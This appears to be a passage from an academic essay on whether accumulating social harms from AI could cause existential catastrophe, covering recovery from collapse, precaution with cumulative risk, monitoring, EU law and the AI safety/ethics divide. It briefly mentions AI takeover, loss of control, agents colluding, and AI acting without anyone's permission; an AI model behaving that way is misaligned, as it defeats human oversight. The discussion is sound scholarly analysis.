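In *Goliath's Curse*, a history of societal collapse, Kemp (2025) contrasts Rome with Cahokia, a city of earthen pyramids on the Mississippi. Cahokia had 10,000 to 15,000 people at its height, about a thousand years ago. Half of them were gone within fifty years of the first signs of trouble. Just over a century later, people had abandoned the whole site and the land for hundreds of kilometres to the south-east, and nobody rebuilt the city. Rome shrank from about a million people to 30,000, but it has 2.8 million today.

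Even Cahokia's collapse was permanent only for the city and its rulers. Native American communities kept much of its culture for centuries. A state's collapse can also leave people better off. Somalia's government fell in 1991, and a decade later 30% fewer mothers were dying in childbirth and extreme poverty had fallen by almost 20%.

Kemp nevertheless expects a global collapse to be much worse than earlier ones. In the interview *'Self-termination is most likely'*, Kemp explains that elites tend to fight to keep their power, and some now have nuclear weapons. People in the past could return fairly easily to farming or foraging, while most people today depend on services they could not replace. These are good reasons to expect more deaths, but they are reasons to expect a permanent collapse only if too few people survive or the survivors cannot rebuild.

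### How many people would have to survive

The researcher Luisa Rodriguez considered catastrophes that kill 50%, 90% and 99.99% of the world's population. Rodriguez thought extinction within about a generation was exceedingly unlikely after the mildest and fairly unlikely even after the worst, which would leave 800,000 people. Rodriguez's best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not at some point between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

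Leftover food and other supplies could keep some survivors alive for one to ten years while they learned to feed themselves. Rodriguez estimates that one to two billion people already do so as subsistence farmers, and expects that more than 50 million of them could carry on after a catastrophe that killed half of humanity but left the climate and infrastructure intact. Rodriguez doubts that civilisation would collapse everywhere in that case, though Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book on rebuilding it from scratch, thinks it might.

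Survivors would also live in many separate groups, which makes it unlikely that all of them would fail. If there are *n* groups and each has a chance *p* of dying out, then:

chance that every group dies out = *p*ⁿ

Suppose eight million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that every group dies out is only about 1 in 3,000. If the survivors instead lived in eight groups of a million, the chance would be 92%, but Rodriguez finds it implausible that a group that large would be so vulnerable.

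The formula assumes that each group's fate is independent of the others'. If a danger that no group could survive has a 5% chance of occurring, the chance of extinction is at least 5%, however many groups there are. A long-lasting change in climate could come close to being such a danger.

Kasirzadeh gives no death toll for the MISTER scenario. The toll would have to be far higher than that of any past disaster for extinction to become likely by this route.

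### How long rebuilding might take

Humanity might survive a collapse but go thousands of years without regaining modern technology. Rodriguez examined this possibility in a draft from 2019 and 2020, later published with a warning that some of it was probably wrong. Farming began independently in several regions after the last ice age, so it would probably begin again. The industrial revolution happened only once, so it is harder to know whether people would repeat it.

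Rodriguez's best guess is that if history ran again, industry would appear about 10,000 years after farming. Survivors would have advantages that early farmers lacked, and Rodriguez guessed how much each would speed up recovery:

| Influence on recovery | Speed compared with the first time |
|---|---|
| Natural resources and leftover machinery | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Knowledge from books and old technology | 1.1 to 2 times |
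| A faster-growing population | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions, norms and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Possible hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

Multiplied together, these factors make recovery about 3 to 90 times as fast, so it would take 100 to 3,700 years. If the first industrial revolution was a lucky accident, recovery might take 1,000 to 33,000 years.

Rodriguez then asks whether people would rebuild before a natural disaster wiped them out. The published figures fit a simple race, in which *T* is the average time to recovery and *E* is the average time to natural extinction:

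chance of recovery = *E* / (*E* + *T*)

Our genus, *Homo*, has survived for so long that *E* is probably at least 870,000 years. If *T* is 30,000 years, the chance of recovery is then about 97%, and with faster recovery it reaches 99.99%. A very cautious estimate, based on the shorter record of *Homo sapiens*, puts *E* at only 14,000 years, which lowers the 97% to 32%.

Institutions and values are the most important factors in the table, and accumulated AI harms would already have damaged them. If they gave survivors no advantage, Rodriguez's best guess for the recovery time would rise to between about 1,100 and 18,000 years. The chance of recovery would still be about 98% or more with the longer estimate of *E*. Decades of lost trust could therefore make recovery several times slower without making it unlikely.

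These numbers are guesses, but others have reached similar conclusions. The literature review *How long until recovery after collapse?* divides recovery into stages, from foraging to farming and eventually to industry, and estimates that it would take about 5,000 years in total. Haydn Belfield, who wrote a chapter in Centeno's collection *How worlds collapse* (2023), thinks unrecoverable collapse is unlikely but can't be ruled out.

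### Why recovery might fail

A common worry is that survivors would lack fuel, because people have already used the coal and oil that were easiest to reach. Rodriguez answers that a single open-pit mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons of coal in 2018, twice what Britain produced in 1850. Survivors could also make charcoal from wood. But such mines will eventually run out, and Rodriguez is much less confident that there would be enough resources to recover from many collapses.

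Civilisation could collapse more than once. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* says that writers on the subject seldom define "recovery", and proposes that a civilisation has recovered once its technology could again cause it to collapse. Even if each recovery had a 97% chance of success, the chance of ten in a row would be 74%, and each attempt would leave less coal for the next.

Survivors could also lose knowledge. Builders in Europe largely forgot how to make concrete after the fall of Rome and didn't master it again until 1824, although the Pantheon was still standing. Small populations are especially vulnerable, because few pupils surpass their teachers, so skills decline from one generation to the next. Rodriguez is reassured by the world's 2.6 million libraries, about 80,000 of them in very dry countries that a nuclear war would probably spare. But books don't teach everything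 a surgeon or an engineer knows. If Park and colleagues are right that people lose skills they delegate to AI, there might also be fewer such experts even before the collapse.

*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026), a study that models how civilisations collapse and recover, recommends preparing "recovery kits" of essential knowledge for survivors. It cites the Svalbard seed vault, which holds more than a million samples, as a similar preparation. The study also warns that survivors might not find the kits, or might need a long time to understand them.

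Another disaster could strike while survivors were weak. In 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, Rodriguez considers a scenario in which survivors fight over supplies for so long that they use up what they need to restart farming, but doubts this would happen everywhere, since fighting over scarce resources has sometimes died down throughout history. Rodriguez is more worried about climate change than in 2020. Extreme warming could last for hundreds of thousands of years and make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers. It would also affect every group of survivors, so having many groups would offer less protection.

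Even a very long collapse need not be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis published in October 2026, treats duration and recoverability separately. To show that a collapse was irreversible, one would have to explain why people could never regain the ability to build a viable civilisation, not just show that they had failed to do so by a certain date. A collapse that lasted 5,000 years would blight the lives of some 200 generations but would not count as an existential catastrophe.

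### Permanent rule without a collapse

Society might also keep running but end up in a state that nobody could change. AI could help a government watch everyone, identify opponents early and enforce its orders without relying on police officers, who might refuse. People could also lose their influence without a dictator taking it from them, as in gradual disempowerment.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* calls a collapse permanent human disempowerment if people lose meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction and permanently have no realistic way to regain it. Relying heavily on AI does not meet this standard, and neither does giving up control for a while. People can keep their influence without supervising every decision, but they need institutions through which they can challenge important decisions and change what AI systems are for.

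The available evidence is mostly about lost influence. The fear of organising that Murray and colleagues found in Uganda and Zimbabwe, for example, might not last. Dictators die, their allies turn on them and other countries intervene. The loss would be existential only if all such routes to recovery were permanently blocked across the whole world.

According to Kemp, every state before today's has ended, after 326 years on average, and empires of more than a million square kilometres lasted only 155 years. A regime with an average lifespan of 326 years and a constant yearly chance of ending would have about a 5% chance of lasting 1,000 years. To raise that to 50%, AI would have to cut the yearly chance of ending from about 0.3% to 0.07%, and even 1,000 years would not be permanent. But these states had rivals, and they needed soldiers and officials who could desert them. A world government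 with automated police might have neither problem, so the historical averages may be a poor guide to how long it would last.

A dictatorship also raises the question of whose influence counts. The dictator is human, so humanity would still control its future in a narrow sense. The failure-mode analysis does not settle how widely people must share influence. Greaves lists a permanent world tyranny as an example of existential catastrophe. That seems right, since almost everyone would have lost any say in what happened next.

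Lock-in of this kind does not support premise 5 as stated, because that premise is about a collapse. Lock-in and collapse also tend to exclude each other. Rodriguez thinks that coercing everyone on Earth would probably require advanced weapons and surveillance, and a society without electricity could not run them. In the comments on the online essay *Irrecoverable collapse*, one reader worries that a collapse could make later global totalitarianism more likely, and another replies that such a government could exist only after substantial recovery. Both could be right. Belfield considers the political systems of a recovered world more important than whether recovery happens.

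If surveillance and manipulation led to permanent tyranny, some social harms would be causes of existential risk. But that argument differs from the five-premise one because it involves no trigger or collapse, and it would need its own evidence that the tyranny could not end.

### Existential, catastrophic or serious

The accumulative hypothesis is about existential catastrophe, but its weaker version, about catastrophic risk, needs only premises 1 to 4. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) says that researchers have no precise definition of a global catastrophe but generally mean serious damage to human well-being worldwide. An even weaker claim is that AI does serious and lasting harm, whether or not society collapses.

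The Dutch benefits scandal is strong evidence that AI can contribute to serious and lasting harm. A global catastrophe followed by recovery is plausible, but nobody has demonstrated that AI harms could lead to one. Failures of banks and power networks offer some support for that possibility, as does history. *The People's History of Collapse*, a review of Kemp's book by a writer who surveys research on collapse, concludes that inequality makes societies fragile and democratic participation makes them more resilient. AI could therefore make societies more vulnerable if it increases inequality and weakens democracy.

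The evidence is weakest for existential catastrophe. Research on recovery suggests that humanity would probably recover from even an extreme collapse. AI could plausibly make tyranny permanent, but this has no precedent. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard accumulating risks as serious but unlikely to be existential.

Permanence doesn't have to be likely, because the argument is about risk, but a low chance of permanence greatly reduces that risk. In the earlier illustration, social harms raised *c*, the chance that a severe shock leads to unrecoverable collapse, to 1%. If only 3% of collapses were unrecoverable, a third of all severe shocks would have to cause a general collapse for *c* to reach 1%.

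Many people who put existential risk first do so because extinction or permanent collapse would deprive all later generations of a future, so even a tiny chance of it matters enormously. That argument would not apply to a collapse from which civilization recovered, and the risk would have to be weighed against other problems in the usual way, by its likelihood and severity. For example, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collapse that killed a tenth of the world's eight billion people amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. That is ample reason to act, but not to put accumulating AI harms ahead of every other danger. Kasirzadeh's intended conclusion, that research on bias or manipulation counts as research on existential risk, would also no longer hold.

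Weakening the claim further, to one of serious and lasting harm, would remove what is new in the argument. AI ethics researchers already accept this weaker claim, which does not involve thresholds, triggers or harms that make one another worse. It would justify tackling each harm separately but give governments no reason to monitor their combined effect.

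## Precaution and monitoring when no single step is dangerous

Governments often act against dangers that nobody has proved, so gaps in the evidence for the five premises do not settle what they should do about AI. But precaution usually means refusing something dangerous. If the accumulative hypothesis is right, there may be no single system dangerous enough to refuse, because one more benefits system or chatbot hardly changes the risk of collapse and may do some good. Philosophers studied this kind of problem long before anyone applied it to AI.

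### The Harmless Torturers

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers with one victim each. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times, and each turn increases his victim's pain by an amount too small to feel. By the end, the victim is in severe pain, and the torturer has clearly acted wrongly because his thousand turns together caused it.

Then the torturers change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit called them the Harmless Torturers and thought each acts just as wrongly as before.

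Parfit offered two explanations of why the torturers act wrongly. If pain can get worse by an amount nobody can feel, each torturer causes a great deal of suffering in total by adding a little to each of a thousand lives. If it can't, no torturer hurts anyone individually, but each acts wrongly because he belongs to a group that together causes agony. Parfit was inclined to believe that imperceptible harms exist, but he preferred to rely on what the group does because fewer people would dispute it. He concluded that people should ask whether an act is "one of a set of acts that will together harm other people", even if it harms nobody by itself.

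Another of Parfit's examples is closer to AI, because AI has many benefits and torture has none. Many fishermen share a lake. Each catches more if he doesn't limit his catch, which reduces each of the others' catches by only a trivial number of fish. Because they all think such trivial effects don't matter, none of them limits his catch, and within a few seasons they can't feed their children.

McMahan (2021), in *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, gives a case that helps show when small harms matter most. A thousand "Inflictors" each give a barely noticeable shock to each of a thousand people, but no two Inflictors share a victim, so a million people feel one slight shock each. Torturers who gave the same number of shocks, but all to the same thousand people, would cause agony. McMahan thinks these torturers act worse than the Inflictors because each torturer contributes to a very great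 harm.

Social harms from AI could resemble either case. If a biased hiring program and a flattering chatbot affect different people and institutions, their harms are wrong but not catastrophic, like the Inflictors' shocks. The harms add up as the torturers' shocks do only if they weaken the same courts, newspapers or public trust.

McMahan also argues that it makes no moral difference whether the rest of a victim's pain comes from other torturers or from insect bites. Similarly, a company that knowingly weakened a declining institution could not excuse itself by saying that most of the decline had other causes.

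Parfit's principle about groups condemns people who know that they would together cause suffering and who believe that enough others will join in. Few AI developers know this about their own work, since nobody has shown that their products would together cause a collapse. Better monitoring could give developers that knowledge and so change what they ought to do, as well as informing regulators.

### A rule that permits every step

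Vredenburgh's rough version of the precautionary principle forbids policies with "a suitable likelihood of a very serious harm". The principle is appealing partly because governments have often ignored early warnings and allowed damage they could have prevented (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Precautionary Principles*). It is meant to stop governments from delaying action, but Thoma (2022) argues in *Time for caution* that it can fail to do so when risks build up over time.

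For example, suppose a government forbids any decision that carries more than a 1% chance of disaster. Companies apply to release 1,000 AI systems, each with an independent 0.01% chance of causing one. The rule permits every application, because 0.01% is far below the limit. But the chance that at least one of the systems causes a disaster is:

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ = about 9.5%

The rule therefore permits each release and forbids all of them together.

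An obvious remedy is to keep a running total of the risk. In the example, the total passes 1% with the 101st system, so the government would have to stop at 100. Thoma argues that the precautionary principle has to constrain decisions over time in some way like this to give the answers its supporters want.

Thoma thinks this version also encourages governments to put off refusing approval. The limit is usually vague, and few people would insist that a risk of 0.995% is acceptable but 1.005% is not, so there is always a case for approving one more system. People also tend to ignore risks they have already taken. If the first 100 systems cause no disaster, the government may start counting the risk from zero again. If it did this after every 100 safe releases, it could approve all 1,000 without thinking it had broken its rule.

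The case for keeping a running total of risk is stronger for accumulating harm than for the separate gambles in the example. A gamble that has turned out well can do no more damage, so it is reasonable to ignore it when assessing the next release. But on the accumulative hypothesis, each system leaves society slightly weaker, and that weakness is still there when the next one arrives, so a government that reset its total to zero would leave out a danger that still existed.

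Vredenburgh uses Thoma's argument to show that the precautionary principle may not require, or even permit, governments to ban risky AI. The principle doesn't specify how many decisions to consider together, so that choice depends on politics and culture. A politician who considers one medical AI system sees a large benefit and a tiny risk, and is likely to conclude that the principle supports using it. If the same politician considers all AI systems together, the principle probably supports caution. Vredenburgh expects politicians to consider decisions one at a time, as they have with climate change.

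The problem also affects decisive risk, because each slightly more capable model may add very little to the chance of a sudden takeover, even if the total chance is high.

### Whether the principle can be rescued

Cappelen and colleagues accept Vredenburgh's argument as a description of politics. They add that even a cautious Europe would achieve little if the United States and China carried on. But they think the principle, applied ideally, would at some point require a ban.

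They argue that this year's decisions affect next year's. Once companies and governments have built AI into their work, it becomes hard to remove, so each year of development makes further development more likely. A decision-maker should count this indirect risk too. In the example, suppose approving the first system makes it 50 percentage points more likely that the other 999 will follow. The approval then adds about 4.8 percentage points to the chance of disaster, and the 1% rule forbids it. If the approval makes the others only 5 points more likely, it adds about 0.5 points, and the rule permits it.

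This part of the reply therefore depends on how strongly one decision commits society to the next. A tax office that dismisses its inspectors and replaces them with software will find that hard to reverse, but an office that keeps inspectors who can switch the software off is much less committed.

Cappelen and colleagues also argue that if the risk grows every year, it must eventually pass any limit the principle sets, even if nobody can tell when. This shows that the principle can forbid an accumulating risk if it applies to the total risk. But Vredenburgh's complaint is that nothing in the principle specifies this, and Cappelen and colleagues assume it in their reply without defending it.

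Applying the principle to the total also has a drawback, because any activity with a constant 0.01% yearly chance of disaster exceeds the 1% limit after 101 years, however useful it is. Most defenders of the principle therefore accept some trade-offs between catastrophic risks and ordinary benefits. As *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* explains, they then seem to need an exemption for very small differences in risk or for risks below some threshold. If a government applied either exemption to one system at a time, it could approve all 1,000.

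Uncertainty about each system's risk makes it even harder to know when to stop. If each system's chance of causing a disaster could be anywhere from 0.002% to 0.05%, the combined chance could pass 1% as early as the 21st system or as late as the 503rd.

A puzzle by the philosopher Warren Quinn suggests a practical way out. A person is paid for each imperceptible increase in their own pain, and eventually suffers so much that they would return all the money to be free of it. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, regards this as an especially clear example of trivial acts that add up to a significant effect. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, apply the idea of a "vague project", which has no definite moment of completion. Someone trying to keep fit, for example, can miss one run without ruining the project, but can't miss every run.

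A person may need to stop somewhere even if no particular stopping point is the only correct one. A government could likewise choose a limit in advance and stick to it, just as it sets a speed limit of 50 even though driving at 51 is hardly more dangerous. It would still need a way to estimate how close it was to the limit.

Cappelen and colleagues think that politicians are more likely to ban dangerous AI after a serious accident than after careful reflection. Vredenburgh agrees about sudden dangers but sees two problems. A system that is slowly losing resilience may have no accident bad enough to prompt a ban until it is close to collapse. A regulator who kept safety rules weak in the hope of a useful accident would also be using its victims as a means to an end. Replying to another critic, Cappelen and colleagues say they propose to use accidents, not to cause or allow them. But if accidents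 come too late, somebody still has to monitor the system directly for lost resilience.

### Who would keep watch

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that accumulating harm is too complex and unpredictable to track, which would make the hypothesis of little use for reducing risk. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is "a key advantage", because a model that includes the connections between the economy, politics and everyday life is more realistic than the paperclip story and can help researchers decide what to monitor. Kasirzadeh also recommends computer simulations to test and refine the hypothesis.

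This reply explains why monitoring would be useful, but not whether it would work. Kasirzadeh leaves open where the thresholds lie, which warning signs are reliable and how researchers could check their models against history. The objection is strong against attempts to predict when society will collapse, but weaker against more modest checks. For example, a hospital does not need a model of the whole world to find out whether its staff can still work without AI.

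Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they learn, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. No single agency could know enough about courts, hospitals and power grids to notice their slow decline. A loose network might react too slowly to one extremely capable system, so advanced AI would have central oversight, with international monitoring of its development, strict rules for developers and plans for emergencies.

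The network would also help with the problem Vredenburgh raises, because someone would be responsible for adding up the harms. Some regulators give each company a risk score and concentrate their inspections on the companies with the highest scores, so they could miss a danger that comes entirely from low-scoring companies.

Information is useful only if somebody has to act on it. Advisory bodies warned the Dutch government about its benefits system years before the cabinet resigned over it. A monitoring network might therefore need the power to demand a public answer from ministers, or to suspend a system during an investigation.

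### What could be measured

Incident databases are the most obvious place to start monitoring small AI harms. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that the AI Incident Database relies on news reports, so it contains what journalists chose to cover. Changes in coverage could greatly distort the trend. The number of recorded incidents rose by 55% from 2024 to 2025, for example, but if the share covered by the news had grown from 10% to 15.5%, the same rise would have appeared even if the number of actual incidents had stayed the same.

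Narayanan and Kapoor recommend requiring organisations to report harmful events and protecting whistleblowers and outside researchers. These measures would reveal some harm that never reaches the news. But an organisation can report only what it recognises as harm. The Dutch tax office, for example, thought it was catching fraudsters.

In 2001 the European Environment Agency wrote that environmental regulators had traditionally dealt poorly with complex, cumulative and indirect effects. It also said that some factors would almost certainly fall outside any risk assessment. For the same reason, a list of known AI harms will always be incomplete.

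A stress test measures whether an organisation could survive a shock, whatever has weakened it, so it doesn't require such a list. Vredenburgh suggests borrowing the method from central banks, which have used it widely since the 2008 financial crisis. Suppose a bank has lent €100 billion and has €8 billion of its own capital. The central bank asks what would happen if the bank lost 5% of its loans. The bank would have €3 billion of capital left. If the rules required €4 billion, it would have to raise more before any crisis began.

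Vredenburgh says that researchers still have to develop such methods for social systems. In one possible version, hospitals and benefits offices would spend a day without their usual AI while inspectors counted how many patients and payments the staff could handle. If a hospital managed 80% of its normal work one year and 60% three years later, that would be direct evidence of lost resilience, which is badly needed to support premise 3. Such tests would help estimate *c* in the earlier arithmetic, the chance that a severe shock leads to unrecoverable collapse, but not *s*, the chance of the shock.

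Some kinds of resilience would be much harder to test. A planned exercise can't show whether frightened people would believe official instructions. Organisations that each passed their own test could also fail in an emergency that hit them all at once, for instance if ten hospitals all planned to call the same team of technicians.

Regulators could look for slow recovery from small shocks as one warning sign. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor describe their work on a different kind of indicator. They plan to turn a project that tests AI agents into an early warning system that would show when agents had become capable enough to transform a particular field. Regulators would then know where to look for harm, but would still have to find out whether there was any.

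Companies also have more reason to be careful when harm is measured well. When a self-driving car injures someone, it is usually clear which company is responsible. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is partly why the safest company, Waymo, has done well while Cruise, which lost its licence, fell behind. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media causes, so unsafe social media companies face less pressure to change. Most of the harms in the accumulative hypothesis are more like those of social media.

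### What European law covers

The European Union's AI Act requires some AI companies to assess and reduce "systemic risk", but its definition of the term fits the accumulative hypothesis poorly. According to Hacker and colleagues, a risk is systemic only if it has a significant impact on the EU market, is specific to the abilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, and can spread at scale to the products that other companies build on them.

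A code of practice from July 2025 gives companies more detailed guidance. It mentions five broad kinds of risk, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, but specifies only four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. This list covers much of the manipulation and insecurity in the MISTER scenario, but not its surveillance, economic destabilisation or discrimination. Companies must also look for risks of all five broad kinds, so discrimination could still enter their assessments, though Hacker and colleagues doubt that it reliably will.

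The code lists "compounding effects" and "difficulty of reversal" among the features that can contribute to a systemic risk, which is close to Kasirzadeh's concern. But the law's view is narrow, in Vredenburgh's terms, because each company assesses its own models. The combined effect of many companies' models could be serious even if each company's assessment was accurate.

The focus on the most advanced models creates another gap. A model can stop counting as one of the most advanced when a better one appears, even if just as many people use it and its risks are unchanged, so harm could accumulate through older AI that has become part of everyday work. The simple model in the Dutch benefits scandal would never have counted as one of the most advanced. The Act has separate requirements for high-risk uses of AI, but they also apply to one system at a time.

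Hacker and colleagues think that the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and search engines, identifies systemic risk better:

| | AI Act | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |
| Main risks | The four risks specified in the code of practice | Illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to public debate, elections and security; harm to public health and children, and gender-based violence |
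| Does the risk have to affect the EU market? | Yes | No |
| How the risk spreads | From a model to the products built on it | Among users |

A search engine can include a chatbot, and a social network can spread a chatbot's output to millions of people. For example, the chatbot Grok produced large numbers of sexual images of people without their consent on the social network X. Under the AI Act, a large platform is generally presumed to have met its duties for a built-in AI model if it has followed the Digital Services Act. Hacker and colleagues think this presumption can work only if the platform assesses the model and its own service together.

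They also propose that the AI Act should define systemic risk separately from which companies have to comply. Lawmakers could then spare small companies the paperwork without implying that smaller models cannot cause serious harm. This would be an improvement, but somebody would still have to assess the combined effect of many models.

### The argument for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor think that accumulating harms are the most important risks from AI, though they doubt that those harms threaten humanity's future. They call AI a "normal" technology, like electricity. They expect its effects to be enormous but to take decades, because organisations have to change how they work. Electricity did little for productivity until factory owners had redesigned their buildings and production lines around it, nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station.

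If AI follows the same pattern, people will have time to notice problems and respond. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a catastrophic takeover speculative. They worry more about discrimination, job losses, inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press, because people and organisations use AI in their own interests and AI amplifies existing social problems. They compare these dangers to the exploitation and harsh working conditions of the Industrial Revolution.

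They see a rough match between their concerns and Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, but note that Kasirzadeh's scenario depends largely on cyberattackers and other hostile groups, whereas they worry about "the current path of capitalism". The essay does not argue in detail for the view that such harms are unlikely to be existential, though the research on recovery from collapse gives that view some support.

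Narayanan and Kapoor also reject basing policy on estimated probabilities of AI catastrophe. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents because there have been many, and poker players can calculate the odds from the rules. AI catastrophe has no similar record or precise model, so experts' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. This objection applies to any attempt to estimate *s* and *c*, but the example with 1,000 systems doesn't depend on their true values. It shows that a rule can permit every step and still forbid the total.

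They recommend making society more resilient instead, partly through policies that would help however AI develops. These include protecting the free press and fair labour markets, hiring more technical experts in government, and building early warning systems. They later wrote in their newsletter that they should have been clearer that resilience matters for diffuse harms as well as catastrophes.

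They oppose "nonproliferation" policies, which limit who can obtain powerful AI. Examples include licences for developers and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that such limits would delay the spread of powerful AI by at most a few months, because the necessary knowledge is widespread and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Governments would then need increasingly harsh controls to maintain the limits.

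Nonproliferation could also make accumulating harms worse. If only a few companies could supply powerful AI, they would gain economic and political power, and a fault in one model could affect every product built on it. Fewer researchers would have the access needed to look for such faults. Similarly, in the 2000s, malicious programs spread through the many computers that ran Microsoft Windows.

Narayanan and Kapoor warn about restrictions using the example of encryption software, which the US government tried to limit because criminals could use it. The government later abandoned those limits, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that resilience also has a poor political record, because it requires money and cooperation from many agencies, while a president can restrict companies with a single order.

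### The argument for restrictions

The later essay replies to the writer Derek Thompson, who agrees that AI has so far had fairly ordinary effects on the economy. But he thinks its dangers are unusual because AI can gain abilities that even its developers did not expect. He thinks this could justify "extraordinary" rules that stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to wait for slow organisations to adopt AI. They also accept that delaying a release can give defenders more time, though they think this helps only if people use the time to prepare.

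Another critic, Scott Alexander, emphasises that AI might improve itself. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that self-improvement would not remove obstacles outside the technology, such as the time people need to test it and reorganise their work. This is a good reason to expect slow changes in a hospital or a court, but it is less reassuring about an AI system that acts without anyone's permission.

They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI changed opinions more than elite debaters did. Changing an opinion or signing a petition requires little sacrifice, so the experiments did not test the prediction directly. But they cast some doubt on it, because they make it harder to assume that the best human persuaders are already close to the limit of what is possible.

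Resilience depends on being able to change course, but Cappelen and colleagues expect AI to become harder to remove as more of the economy relies on it. If they are right, a government that waits for good evidence of harm may get it only when the remedy has become very expensive. Wider access also makes the total harm harder to control, as in Parfit's example of the lake, because a regulator cannot negotiate with millions of people running AI on their own computers the way it could with a few companies.

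Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that some of their proposals could backfire. Open-weight models help spread power and let more people build defences, but they could make superintelligent AI harder to control, if it proves possible. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend promoting competition and wide access cautiously, and being ready to change policy if AI develops differently from what they expect. Supporters of restriction think a change of policy would then come too late, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

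For most social harms, governments can restrict how people use AI without restricting who may have it. They could require a person to review every accusation of benefit fraud, or ban police from using face recognition at protests, and neither rule would give a few companies control of the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor think regulators are right to focus more on the use of AI than on its development. Such rules can also limit total use, for example by capping the share of benefit decisions that an agency may automate, so that officials do not have to judge each new system in isolation.

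## What the argument means for the split between AI safety and AI ethics

Tracking accumulating harm would take researchers from both AI safety and AI ethics. Few of them work with the other field, and some see it as a rival for money and attention. Kasirzadeh thinks the accumulative hypothesis gives them a reason to connect their work. Whether it can bring the fields together depends partly on how deep the split is and what sustains it.

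### How far apart the fields are

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers, about half from each field, and had OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna read all but 19 of them. The model scored each paper from 1 to 4 for engagement, or how directly it discusses the other field's positions. It also scored integration, or how far the paper combines both fields' concerns. Counting scores of 3 and 4 as high gives four kinds of paper:

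| Kind of paper | What it does | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Neither discusses the other field's positions nor combines the two fields' concerns | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Includes both fields' concerns but avoids their disagreements | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | Discusses the other field's positions and connects the two fields' concerns | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
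| Radical confrontation | Discusses the other field mainly to reject its approach | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Ethics papers are more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field, but open hostility is rare in both. The dispute may be fiercer on social media and on the forums where much safety work first appears, but the collection mostly leaves out both sources.

The scores for the 95.4% of papers in the top row show only that these papers don't discuss the tensions between the fields, although Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to do so. Someone working on image recognition for blurred photographs has no obvious reason to discuss them. Much of the 95.4% could be ordinary specialisation, as in medicine, where most papers on heart surgery don't cover tobacco taxes.

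The scoring is also fairly rough. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of the papers themselves. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement with the model was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever the scores differed and changed their own scores if the reasons convinced them. This raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62, so the higher figures are not an independent check. Only 100 of the 272 were a random sample of disengaged papers. If 2% of the papers the model labelled disengaged were mislabelled, it would have missed about 67 papers, more than all the bridging papers it found.

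The papers' subjects are more informative. Both fields also study malicious use and data of unknown origin, though often with different aims. When a model is opaque, ethics researchers tend to ask whether a rejected applicant can understand and challenge the decision. Safety researchers more often look for mechanisms inside the model that would help them monitor or control it. Some subjects belong almost entirely to one field. Ethics researchers study racial disparity and the lack of any appeal against automated decisions, while safety researchers study AI agents that collude with one another and outsiders who tamper with an agent's rewards.

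AI safety and AI ethics overlap most often on values. About 31% of the bridging papers deal with moral reasoning, such as whose values a model should learn, compared with about 10% of disengaged papers. None of the 59 bridging papers works on making models robust against attack, a subject of about 20% of disengaged papers. Only six of the papers that engage with or combine the two fields discuss whether many AI systems can be dangerous together when each is safe alone. This is the rarest theme among those papers and the one that matters most to the accumulative hypothesis.

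Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examine who works with whom in the two fields. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences, used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 on safety or ethics, and linked researchers who had written papers together. They report that 83.1% of collaborations were between two safety researchers or two ethics researchers. They could connect only 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher within five steps from co-author to co-author, compared with 21.5% when they assigned the labels at random.

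Roytburg and Miller also conclude that the connection between the fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But the figure was 52.9% when researchers were labeled at random, so most of this concentration comes from the shape of the network, not the split. More hopefully, 51% of researchers with at least two papers in the collection had used terms from both fields, although a single keyword could be enough to put someone in that group.

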